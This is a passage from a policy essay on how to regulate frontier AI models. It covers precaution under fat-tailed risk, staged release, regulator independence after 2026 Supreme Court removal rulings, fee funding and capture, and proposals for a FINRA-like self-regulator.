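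Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who later ran the White House office that reviews regulations, criticized the strong form of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Blocking something also carries risks. A country that closes its nuclear power stations for safety may burn more coal, which also kills people. If the principle forbids every action that might do serious harm, it forbids both running the stations and closing them, so the government has no permitted option. Sunstein argued that the principle seems to give guidance only because people look at one set of risks, usually the vivid or unfamiliar ones, and overlook the others.

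The weak form survives this objection, but it rebuts only the argument that a government must wait for proof. It leaves open which measure to take and how much to spend on it.

### When the worst case dominates

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman gave a reason why the risks on two sides may not balance. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he examined how the probability of a disaster falls as its size grows. The table compares two invented cases. A loss ten times as large is a tenth as likely in the fat-tailed case and a hundredth as likely in the thin-tailed case.

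| Size of loss | Fat tail: probability | Fat tail: expected loss | Thin tail: probability | Thin tail: expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10% | $100 million | 10% | $100 million |
| $10 billion | 1% | $100 million | 0.1% | $10 million |
| $100 billion | 0.1% | $100 million | 0.001% | $1 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.01% | $100 million | 0.00001% | $0.1 million |

If the tail is thin, an analyst can safely ignore the largest disasters because they add almost nothing to the total. With a fat tail, each further row adds another $100 million, so the total depends on where the analyst stops counting. Weitzman argued that climate change has a fat tail because the climate record is too short to rule out extreme warming. In his model, harm also rises so steeply near total ruin that the expected loss is infinite. The result of an ordinary cost-benefit analysis then depends on the analyst's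 guess about the worst cases.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that this holds only under special assumptions about the tail and about how people value survival. Societies would spend far more on watching for asteroids if they treated avoiding a tiny chance of ruin as worth any sacrifice. Weitzman accepted that an analyst needs some upper limit on the loss and that the results depend heavily on that limit. Even so, a calculation based on the most likely outcomes can miss most of the risk.

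Sunstein came to a similar position. He rejects precaution as a general rule but accepts it when the worst outcome would be catastrophic, nobody can put a probability on it, and preventing it would not create comparable dangers. The last condition is the hard one for AI, because delay could be dangerous too. Amodei fears that if democracies slow down, authoritarian states will build powerful AI first. A delayed model might also have helped to stop a pandemic. A regulator who considers the extreme risks of releasing a model but not those of delaying it has assumed that delay is safer.

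### Disputed probabilities in AI

Carpenter and Ezell describe two kinds of ignorance about AI. Under Knightian uncertainty, officials can list the possible harms but cannot give them reliable probabilities. Under what John Kay and Mervyn King call radical uncertainty, officials cannot even list all the harms. Carpenter and Ezell also mention the common mistake of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

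The threshold rule needs a probability, but even when people disagree about that probability, they can use the rule to find which decisions depend on the disagreement. Suppose an optimist puts the chance of serious harm at 0.1% and a pessimist at 10% for each of three imaginary decisions.

| Decision | Loss compared with benefit | Threshold | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the tone of a hosted chatbot | 4 times | 20% | Allow | Allow |
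| Release a hosted model that is good at hacking | 99 times | 1% | Allow | Block |
| Publish the weights of a model that can help to design a pathogen | 9,999 times | 0.01% | Block | Block |

A hundredfold disagreement about the probability of disaster affects the decision only in the middle row. A regulator could decide the other two cases without resolving that disagreement, if both sides accepted the rough ratio of loss to benefit. Often they will not, because people who think disaster is unlikely also tend to think it would be smaller.

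Some writers would ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule gives a firm answer, but the answer is nearly always to block the model, because someone can imagine a disaster from almost any capable model. If someone also imagines a disaster that the blocked model would have prevented, the rule may give no answer. Carpenter and Ezell would at least have officials consider how people would respond to an imagined disaster.

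Regulators can use fixed error rates to make decisions without knowing how likely a catastrophe is. For example, an official can require that a model fail a defined test less than once in 10,000 attempts. This requirement works only for faults that testers can recognise and repeat.

Brainard's principle recommends a small dose of a tool with uncertain effects, but this mostly restates the disagreement over AI. People who fear regulation see regulation as the tool and take the principle as advice to regulate lightly, while people who fear AI see the model as the tool and take it as advice to release slowly. The exceptions to the principle are more useful because they depend on the factual question of whether the authority can correct its mistake at the next meeting. It often can if the model is on its developer's own computers, but it cannot if the weights have been published.

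The precautionary principle leaves a similar gap. Its weak form is an answer to critics who want proof of harm before any rule. Broughel is slightly less strict about existential risks. He accepts that they may need more aggressive measures, but only once someone has shown that the danger is large enough. The dispute is then about what evidence would show this, which the principle does not specify.

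Estimating the value of waiting is more useful, because it requires both sides to name a test and a date. In the earlier example, a model would either bring $10 billion or cost $990 billion, and a three-month test would catch 90% of harmful models. The pessimist, who puts the chance of harm at 10%, wants to wait. The optimist, who puts it at 0.1%, narrowly prefers not to, because the test would prevent an expected loss of $0.89 billion but the delay would cost about $1 billion. If the test took one month and the delay cost a third as much, the optimist would wait too.

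A pass would not quite persuade the pessimist, whose estimate would fall from 10% to about 1.1%, still slightly above the threshold. If the test caught 95% of harmful models, the estimate would fall to about 0.6%, and the pessimist would agree to release. Spending on faster, more accurate tests can therefore bring people to the same decision even if they still disagree about the odds. A pause with no specified test is harder to defend. The proposed perplexity limits are at least each tied to a safety milestone.

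### Releasing in stages

Staged release provides evidence from real use while limiting how many people an undiscovered fault can hurt. OpenAI tried it in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published the smallest version in February, held back the largest for fear of misuse, and released larger versions in steps until November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The limited release of GPT-5.6 in 2026 followed the same approach over a shorter period.

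The size of each step determines the risk. By the rule of three, n uses without a serious fault suggest a rate below 3/n. If the developer then allows k times as many uses, the expected number of faults in the next stage is at most about

(3 / n) × kn = 3k

A tenfold expansion therefore risks up to about 30 faults, and a doubling risks up to about 6, however large the earlier stage was. Thirty wrong answers about tax may be tolerable, but even one case of helping someone cause an epidemic is too many, so the developer would have to watch for near misses instead, such as a model giving an attacker part of the instructions.

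The calculation also assumes that later users resemble earlier ones. Developers usually begin with partners they trust, who are the people least likely to attempt a biological attack, so a first stage without incidents is good evidence about accidents but not about misuse. Developers also need to be able to withdraw a model at every stage, and OpenAI gave up that ability each time it published a version of GPT-2.

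### What happens if nobody decides

Makena stayed on sale while its maker and the FDA argued, because the law kept the drug approved by default. Approvals that expire reverse this default. In the European Union, a conditional approval for a medicine lasts one year, and the company must apply to renew it. This gives the company a reason to produce its evidence on time, because delay does not keep the product on the market.

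A regulator could permit a hosted AI model for six months and renew the permission only after seeing the logs of serious incidents. A threat to let the permission lapse would be believable for a new model with few customers. It would be much less believable once hospitals had built their systems around the model, so the regulator might first bar new customers and give existing ones time to switch.

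ARI sets different defaults for different disputes. If a developer and the regulator disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, development or deployment stops until they settle it. The conditions for stopping would already be in the developer's safety framework, so neither side would have to invent them during the dispute. ARI's 72-hour emergency orders, by contrast, lapse if a court has not ruled within a fixed period, even if the government has asked it for an extension.

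The court could uphold an emergency order only with substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This protects developers from officials who act on a hunch or a grudge, but it also means the court would usually allow release when the feared harm is one nobody has yet seen. Accepting test results as evidence of imminent harm would make orders in such cases easier to uphold, and the statute should specify whether the court may do so.

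Laws can expire too, as ARI's whole scheme would after nine years. Its blueprint staggers reviews of each function through the later years and has the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examine each function before the scheme ends. Unlike the lapse of a temporary permission, which stops the product, the lapse of a temporary safety law removes restrictions.

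The 1992 law that charges drug companies fees to pay for FDA reviewers expires every five years unless Congress renews it, and this arrangement has worked well. Congress has renewed the law each time and used the renewals to change other rules, including allowing approval based on one trial in 1997 and strengthening the FDA's monitoring powers in 2007. Renewal is fairly secure because companies and patients would both suffer if the FDA lost its reviewers. An AI safety law would lack that protection if developers expected to gain from its expiry. Congress could make renewal more secure by tying the law to something developers want, such as permission to release a model nationwide under a single set of tests.

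## Political independence, staff and funding

Politicians and companies both have reasons to pressure the officials who carry out a regulator's legal duties. Congress has protected few agencies from that pressure as thoroughly as it has the Federal Reserve.

### How Congress insulated the Fed

The Fed's seven governors serve 14-year terms that begin two years apart. If every governor served a full term, a U.S. president would need most of two terms to choose a majority. Many governors leave early, so presidents usually choose more of them than this schedule implies. The Federal Reserve System, not the White House, chooses the regional bank presidents who also vote on interest rates.

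Federal Reserve governors also have for-cause removal protection: the president may dismiss them for misconduct or neglect, but not for refusing to cut interest rates. Congress included the protection in 1913, dropped it in 1933, perhaps by accident, and restored it in 1935 (Tarullo, 2025).

Most agencies have to ask Congress for money every year. The Fed funds itself with interest from bonds it owns and fees from banks, and pays what is left to the Treasury. In 2023 it lost about $114 billion because it paid banks more interest than it earned, but it still did not have to ask Congress for money.

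### Independence and inflation

Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988 and scored each central bank's independence on a scale up to 4. Inflation averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which scored 4, and 7.6% in New Zealand, which scored 1. Independence had no visible connection with growth or unemployment, so low inflation seemed to have no economic downside.

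Sixteen countries are a small sample, and a central bank may not operate as the law describes. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) studied up to 72 countries in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*. Legal independence was associated with lower inflation only in industrial countries. In developing countries, turnover of central bank governors was a better predictor of inflation.

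Central bank independence and low inflation may also share a cause. The economist Adam Posen argued that where banks and savers lobby hard against inflation, governments keep inflation low and make the central bank independent. Campillo and Miron (1997), in *Why Does Inflation Differ Across Countries?*, found that independence explained little of the difference in inflation between countries once they controlled for factors such as openness to trade and past inflation.

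The early correlation therefore probably overstates what a statute can do, but extreme political control still looks harmful. President Erdoğan of Turkey, who believes that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021. The bank then cut its rate from 19% to 14% in late 2021, while inflation was rising. Annual inflation passed 85% in October 2022. Energy prices rose everywhere that year, but few countries had inflation near that level.

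### Why supervision is a harder case

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets out four conditions in *Unelected Power* (2018) for handing a decision to officials whom politicians cannot dismiss. The goal is clear enough for the public to check whether it is being met, public opinion about the goal is fairly settled, politicians have trouble keeping their own promises about it, and the officials do not have to make large choices about who gains and who loses.

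Setting interest rates comes close to meeting these conditions. Bank supervision is further from meeting them, because nobody publishes a target for soundness and each order applies to one named bank. American law treats the two differently. Tarullo explains that courts review the Fed's bank regulations and enforcement orders as they would any agency's, but since a 1929 ruling they have not reviewed its monetary policy.

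Supervisors do need some protection, though. In 1987 five US senators met regulators on behalf of Charles Keating, a political donor whose savings institution, Lincoln, was under investigation. Regulators did not seize Lincoln until 1989, and its failure cost taxpayers more than $3 billion.

Blocking an AI model is closer to bank supervision than to monetary policy, because there is no agreed numerical target, the order affects one company, and people disagree about how much risk is worth taking. These are reasons to let elected politicians decide the acceptable level of risk, but much weaker reasons to let them influence test findings.

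### Two rulings on one day

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided two cases about officials President Trump had dismissed. One concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The statute allowed a president to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Trump v. Slaughter* the Court held, 6 to 3, that this limit was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had upheld it.

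The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, and that anyone else who uses it acts on the president's behalf. They must therefore answer to the president, who must be free to dismiss them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists what the Court counted as executive power: making binding rules for private parties, deciding cases in-house, and suing in federal court. Dozens of agencies do these things under similar statutes, so their members have probably also lost their protection against dismissal without cause.

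The second case concerned Lisa Cook, a Fed governor. In August 2025 Trump told her that he was removing her because she might have made false statements on mortgage agreements. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to leave her in office while the lawsuit continues. It said the president should first have explained the evidence and given her a chance to respond. The Court did not decide whether the accusation, if true, would justify removal, but it said that "cause" must be substantial. Otherwise any past misstep could serve as a pretext, and governors would know this when they voted.

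The Court also upheld the Fed's protection on historical grounds. Congress chartered national banks in 1791 and 1816 and left both largely outside presidential control. Private stockholders chose 20 of the second bank's 25 directors. According to the majority, the Fed continues that tradition. In her dissent in *Slaughter*, Justice Sotomayor asked why only an agency that influences monetary policy should escape the rule.

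It is also unclear how much of the Fed is exempt. Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* lists the status of the Fed's functions other than monetary policy among the open questions, and a post on Notice & Comment argues that monetary policy is hard to tell apart from other economic regulation. Tarullo described the practical problem before the rulings. If a president could dismiss a governor over a bank rule but not over interest rates, a president who was angry about rates could cite a bank rule, and a court would have to work out the real reason.

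### What the rulings mean for an AI agency

An AI regulator has no eighteenth-century predecessor, so it cannot rely on the Fed's exception. Congress cannot easily get around this by giving the job to the Fed. Jones Day's *SCOTUS* quotes the Court's warning that Congress may not give the Fed regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy".

If Congress created a five-member AI commission that could write safety rules and block models, the president could almost certainly dismiss all five members at will. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress could still limit the president's influence by requiring Senate confirmation of members, a quorum, or a supermajority vote to act. If the president's party held three seats and every decision needed four votes, at least one member of the other party would have to agree.

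But the president could dismiss the two members from the other party and not replace them, which would leave the commission unable to act. Under a law like the MONITOR Act, where a model needs approval, no new model could then go on sale. Under a law like the FRONTIER Act, where officials must step in to block a model, every new model could go on sale, so a president who wanted no regulation could get it by leaving the seats empty.

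Congress could also decide more in the statute itself. If the statute sets a clear duty, such as testing whether each frontier model can help with biological weapons, a court can enforce it no matter who runs the agency. The wording has to be precise, because courts no longer defer to agencies' readings of vague laws.

A third possibility is to separate measurement from enforcement. The Court did not define the limits of executive power, and an office that only tests models and publishes the results may fall outside them. Congress could place such an office in the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a single 15-year term and does not report to the president. Under a 1986 ruling, officials whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws, so another agency would have to act on the results. The office's legal position would also be weaker if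 it had to force a developer to hand over a model.

### Agencies that never had protection

The heads of the FDA and the EPA have always served at the president's pleasure, so *Slaughter* changed little for them. They have relied on other protections: published reasons, career scientists who write most decisions, and courts that can overturn a decision the evidence does not support.

A public scientific record and court review can protect a regulator from political interference, but they work slowly. In December 2011 the FDA was ready to let girls of any age buy the emergency contraceptive Plan B One-Step without a prescription, but the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled it. Because the FDA's scientific conclusions were on record, a federal judge could compare them with her decision. In April 2013 he called the refusal politically motivated and ordered the agency to lift the restrictions.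 The ruling came 16 months after the refusal, and a frontier AI model can be several generations out of date after that long.

The EPA's soot standard survived a change of government because it had a firm basis in statute, but its greenhouse-gas rules, which had a weaker one, did not.

CAISI has none of these protections yet. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months, according to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026). The administration had already replaced its first choice for the post because he had once worked for Anthropic.

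### Fees from the companies

Even if an agency's leaders are protected from dismissal, Congress or a president can control it by withholding money. The FDA has partly addressed this by charging the companies it regulates. In the 2026 fiscal year, drug companies paid about $4.7 million for each application with clinical data. Fees from all industries supply nearly half of the FDA's budget of roughly $7 billion, and about two-thirds of what it spends on human drugs.

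In return for fees from drug companies, the FDA accepts targets, such as completing 90% of standard reviews of new drugs within ten months of accepting the application. *Industry funding of the FDA* (Berndt et al., 2005) found that the fees shortened reviews by more than the existing trend would have. The share of drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons did not change significantly, though withdrawals are too rare to rule out a modest effect.

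Three features make it safer for the FDA to charge fees to the companies it regulates. A company pays before the decision, and pays the same whether the FDA approves or refuses the drug. It cannot take the application to another American regulator. And the FDA may spend the fees only if Congress keeps its own contribution above a set minimum. The weak point is the negotiation every five years, when the FDA and the industry agree on the next set of targets and companies ask for faster reviews.

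### How much capture there is

Capture happens when a regulator drifts towards serving the industry it regulates. The classic explanation, from George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), is that a few companies with a great deal at stake will organise and lobby, while millions of consumers who each lose a little will not.

Critics of the FDA most often cite its approval of Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug. In November 2020 none of the agency's outside advisers voted that the drug's one positive trial was good evidence of benefit. The FDA approved it anyway in June 2021, on the ground that it removed a protein from the brain. A congressional investigation later found that FDA staff had worked unusually closely with the manufacturer, Biogen, and had not properly documented their contacts. Biogen announced in 2024 that it would stop selling the drug.

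Critics also point to the jobs regulators take after they leave. Bien and Prasad (2016), in *Future jobs of FDA's haematology-oncology reviewers*, found that 15 of 26 reviewers of cancer and blood drugs who had left the agency went on to work or consult for the industry. This does not show that they had been lenient. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, found that more bank regulators moved to the private sector when enforcement was strict, which suggests that employers were paying for knowledge of the rules rather than rewarding favours.

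The Office of Thrift Supervision provides the clearest evidence that fees can corrupt a regulator. It was funded by fees from the savings institutions it oversaw, and it competed with other regulators because a lender could often switch between them by changing its charter. Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, moved to the office in 2007. Washington Mutual, which the office also regulated, supplied 12–15% of its revenue and in 2008 became the largest bank failure in American history. Congress abolished the office in 2010.

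An AI regulator's funding would be more concentrated from the start. If five developers shared its costs equally, each would supply 20%, a larger share than Washington Mutual supplied to its regulator. The law would have to fix the fees, so that no developer could threaten to withhold them, and ensure that developers had no other regulator to switch to.

### The price of an engineer

Money matters more for an AI regulator than for most regulators because its staff are so expensive. Mark Thomas, a recent Harvard Law School graduate who has written the most detailed plan for an industry-run AI regulator, uses about $1 million a year as a benchmark for a good AI engineer's pay. The ordinary federal pay scale tops out just under $200,000. At Thomas's figure, CAISI's 2026 appropriation of $15 million would pay for 15 people, with nothing left for computers, and the proposed $100 million would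 pay for 100.

Some people will accept much lower pay to do public work, and agencies such as the Fed and the SEC already have their own, higher pay scales. Even so, a five-to-one pay gap is hard to overcome by relying on public spirit. Most people who have worked on frontier models did so at a developer, and many hold shares in one, so strict conflict-of-interest rules would further reduce the number of people a regulator could hire.

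### A private regulator for AI

A self-regulatory organisation is a private industry body that writes and enforces binding rules under a government agency's supervision. It can pay market salaries because its staff are not civil servants. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. A firm must join FINRA before it can trade securities for the public. FINRA examines its members, charges them fees, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals.

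In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) proposed in April that frontier AI developers regulate each other. He argues that careful developers lose customers to competitors because they release later. Binding rules would delay every developer equally, and a statute could protect developers from antitrust law when they agree on safety standards. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, has a budget of $1.3 billion, which shows that an industry can pay for serious oversight.

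The details come from Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), published in July:

- *Membership* would be compulsory for any developer with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations. The government supervisor would control this threshold, because members could use it to shut out rivals or load costs onto them.
- *The board* would have two or three more independent governors than industry ones. The developers would elect the industry governors, and all would serve staggered terms of more than four years. Only the board could remove them.
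- *Rules* would need the supervisor's approval. The supervisor could also request a rule by a deadline, and write its own if the answer was inadequate.
- *Enforcement* would rest on examiners who audited developers from the choice of training data onwards. Models would have to pass safety tests before use, including use inside the company. A developer could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor, then to a federal court.
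- *Funding* would come from a levy on companies that sell computing power, who would pass it on to their customers.

Thomas cares most about the board because he expects every government agency to follow the president's wishes after *Slaughter*. A private board would be out of the president's reach, but it would be less secure against the industry. With 12 independent and 10 industry governors, as at FINRA, a majority is 12, so the industry governors need only two more votes if they vote together. They would still need only two if the independent governors had a margin of three seats. Thomas would also require each new independent governor to win the votes of a majority of the industry governors, so that the companies respect the choice, but this would let the companies veto anyone likely to be hard on them.

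The levy has a similar flaw. Thomas wants it to dilute each developer's influence over the regulator's budget, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon both sell computing power and develop models.

He would deal with foreign models by regulating the American companies that offer them. A cloud company could host a Chinese model only after the model had passed the same tests. This would cover most business use, but not a person who downloads the weights at home.

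### From Google to a stalled order

Google adopted the FINRA structure in a policy paper in June. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own version. As Kahn describes it, the leading developers would pay for a standards body whose board included independent experts and people from the open-source community. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, passing them could become a condition of distributing a model in the United States.

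Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, preferred it to direct government regulation. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, objected that it needed independent audits and a precise timetable for becoming mandatory.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an independent body that would report to the SEC. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), reprinting a Bloomberg report, said the plan was meant to satisfy both banks worried about cyberattacks and developers frustrated by the improvised restrictions of June. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it. Nobody had settled who would pay, what the tests would cover, or how the SEC, which has no expertise in biological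 weapons, would oversee the tests.

Officials circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation. The order then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. By December the White House was instead using the voluntary accord and its outside auditors. The three bills in Congress would all put a regulator in the Commerce Department.

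An order could not have created the full design because, as Thomas accepts, only Congress can make membership compulsory and the rules binding. He suggests that until Congress acts, the president could use the Defense Production Act to let developers form a voluntary body without breaking antitrust law, and federal agencies could buy only from developers that followed its standards.

### Objections to a FINRA for AI

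FINRA has a mixed record. Kahn reports that a former enforcement chief thinks its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label brokerages as high-risk but labelled none in the first year, although a consulting firm had identified at least 13 candidates from public records.

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (Steele, 2026), written for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, former Treasury official Graham Steele draws on the history of financial crises. He would allow self-regulatory organisations a narrow role but not let them replace public oversight, and he warns against a system that locks in a few incumbents at the public's expense. Thomas replies that every kind of regulator risks capture, and that developers already influence policy through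 private lobbying, whereas a formal body would at least work on the record. This is a reasonable reply, but developers could vote on the rules in such a body, which they cannot do as lobbyists.

Three authors at the Council on Foreign Relations and Brookings accept the general idea and criticise the design. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare industry funding to the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which took their fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. They would separate three jobs:

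- Only money from outside the industry would pay for defining what "safe" means.
- Developers would pay for shared testing tools.
- Research institutions with a record of public service would run the tests.

This protects the standards better than a board majority does, though someone would have to raise the outside money every year. Nguyen and colleagues would also tie the developers' payments to guaranteed access, including to models used internally, so that a company could not quietly stop paying or cut off access.

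They warn that a body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and that some of its findings would be state secrets, a problem FINRA has never had. They propose three levels of disclosure from the start: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer and classified details for the government. They also think the science of testing is too immature to certify a particular model, so they would certify a developer's testing and monitoring processes instead.

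Critics on the right have constitutional objections. Morgan argues for the Washington Legal Foundation in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (2026) that FINRA is already unconstitutional, because the people who enforce federal law for it are not appointed as the Constitution requires. The courts have not gone that far. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a district court rejected a broader challenge, as Joseph Hoefer notes in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). Hoefer supports an AI version if a federal agency reviews serious sanctions before they take effect and the law expires after five years.

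Frazier (2026) explains the difficulty with that condition in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman wanted the government to hold its power over private bodies in reserve and hoped never to use it. By 1975 Congress had given the SEC much more power to review and rewrite those bodies' rules. Frazier expects government supervision to grow in the same way for AI. Loose supervision would let a private body use public power without answering to the public, but tight supervision would bring back the delays. It would also end the independence that Thomas hopes for, because a supervisor whom the president can dismiss would have the final word.

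Frazier would divide the work, with one private body testing for cyber risks under the government's cybersecurity agency and another testing for biological risks under the health department. CAISI would set minimum standards for all the private bodies, and only government could block a model or exclude a company. Specialised bodies would know more about their own fields. But a frontier model is general, so it would have to go through several of them, and a danger such as loss of control over the model does not clearly belong to any department. Frazier concedes that developers might choose the most lenient regulator, and the Office of Thrift Supervision is a strong reason to take that risk seriously.

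*Governing AI Without Agencies* argues that the United States will rely heavily on self-regulation in the near term, whether or not that is the best design, because the courts have weakened the agencies that would otherwise regulate AI.

### Building up CAISI instead

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would build on an existing office, CAISI. Congress would make it permanent, fund it properly and let it hire quickly at competitive salaries, with industry experts serving temporarily. Its director would report to the Commerce Secretary or another cabinet member. CAISI would have access to classified computers, certify outside assessors, and measure how far AI is speeding up its own development. Once CAISI had the staff, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release.

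CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model. The developer would make the final decision and publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them.

| | Thomas | Hassabis | Treasury-backed plan | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | A private body | A private body | An independent body | CAISI |
| Who oversees it | A new supervisor built from part of CAISI | The federal government | The SEC | A cabinet member |
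| Who pays | Sellers of computing power | Leading developers | Undecided in July | Congress |
| Tests binding on release | Yes | Later, if the tests work | Undecided in July | No |

Thomas agrees that CAISI has the expertise to build around, but doubts that Congress would ever let a civil servant earn $1 million. Congress has never given an ordinary regulator industry funding, market pay and fast rule-making together. But it has come closer than he suggests, since the FDA collects fees from industry and the SEC pays higher salaries. Even if CAISI had both, the president could still dismiss its director, though the same is true of the supervisor in Thomas's plan.

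However, letting developers release a model whenever CAISI misses its deadline would undermine the agency's funding. Drug companies support the FDA's fees because a late review keeps their products off the market, so they want the agency to have enough reviewers. Under OpenAI's plan, a late review would not delay a model's release, and an understaffed CAISI would suit any company that did not want its model examined.
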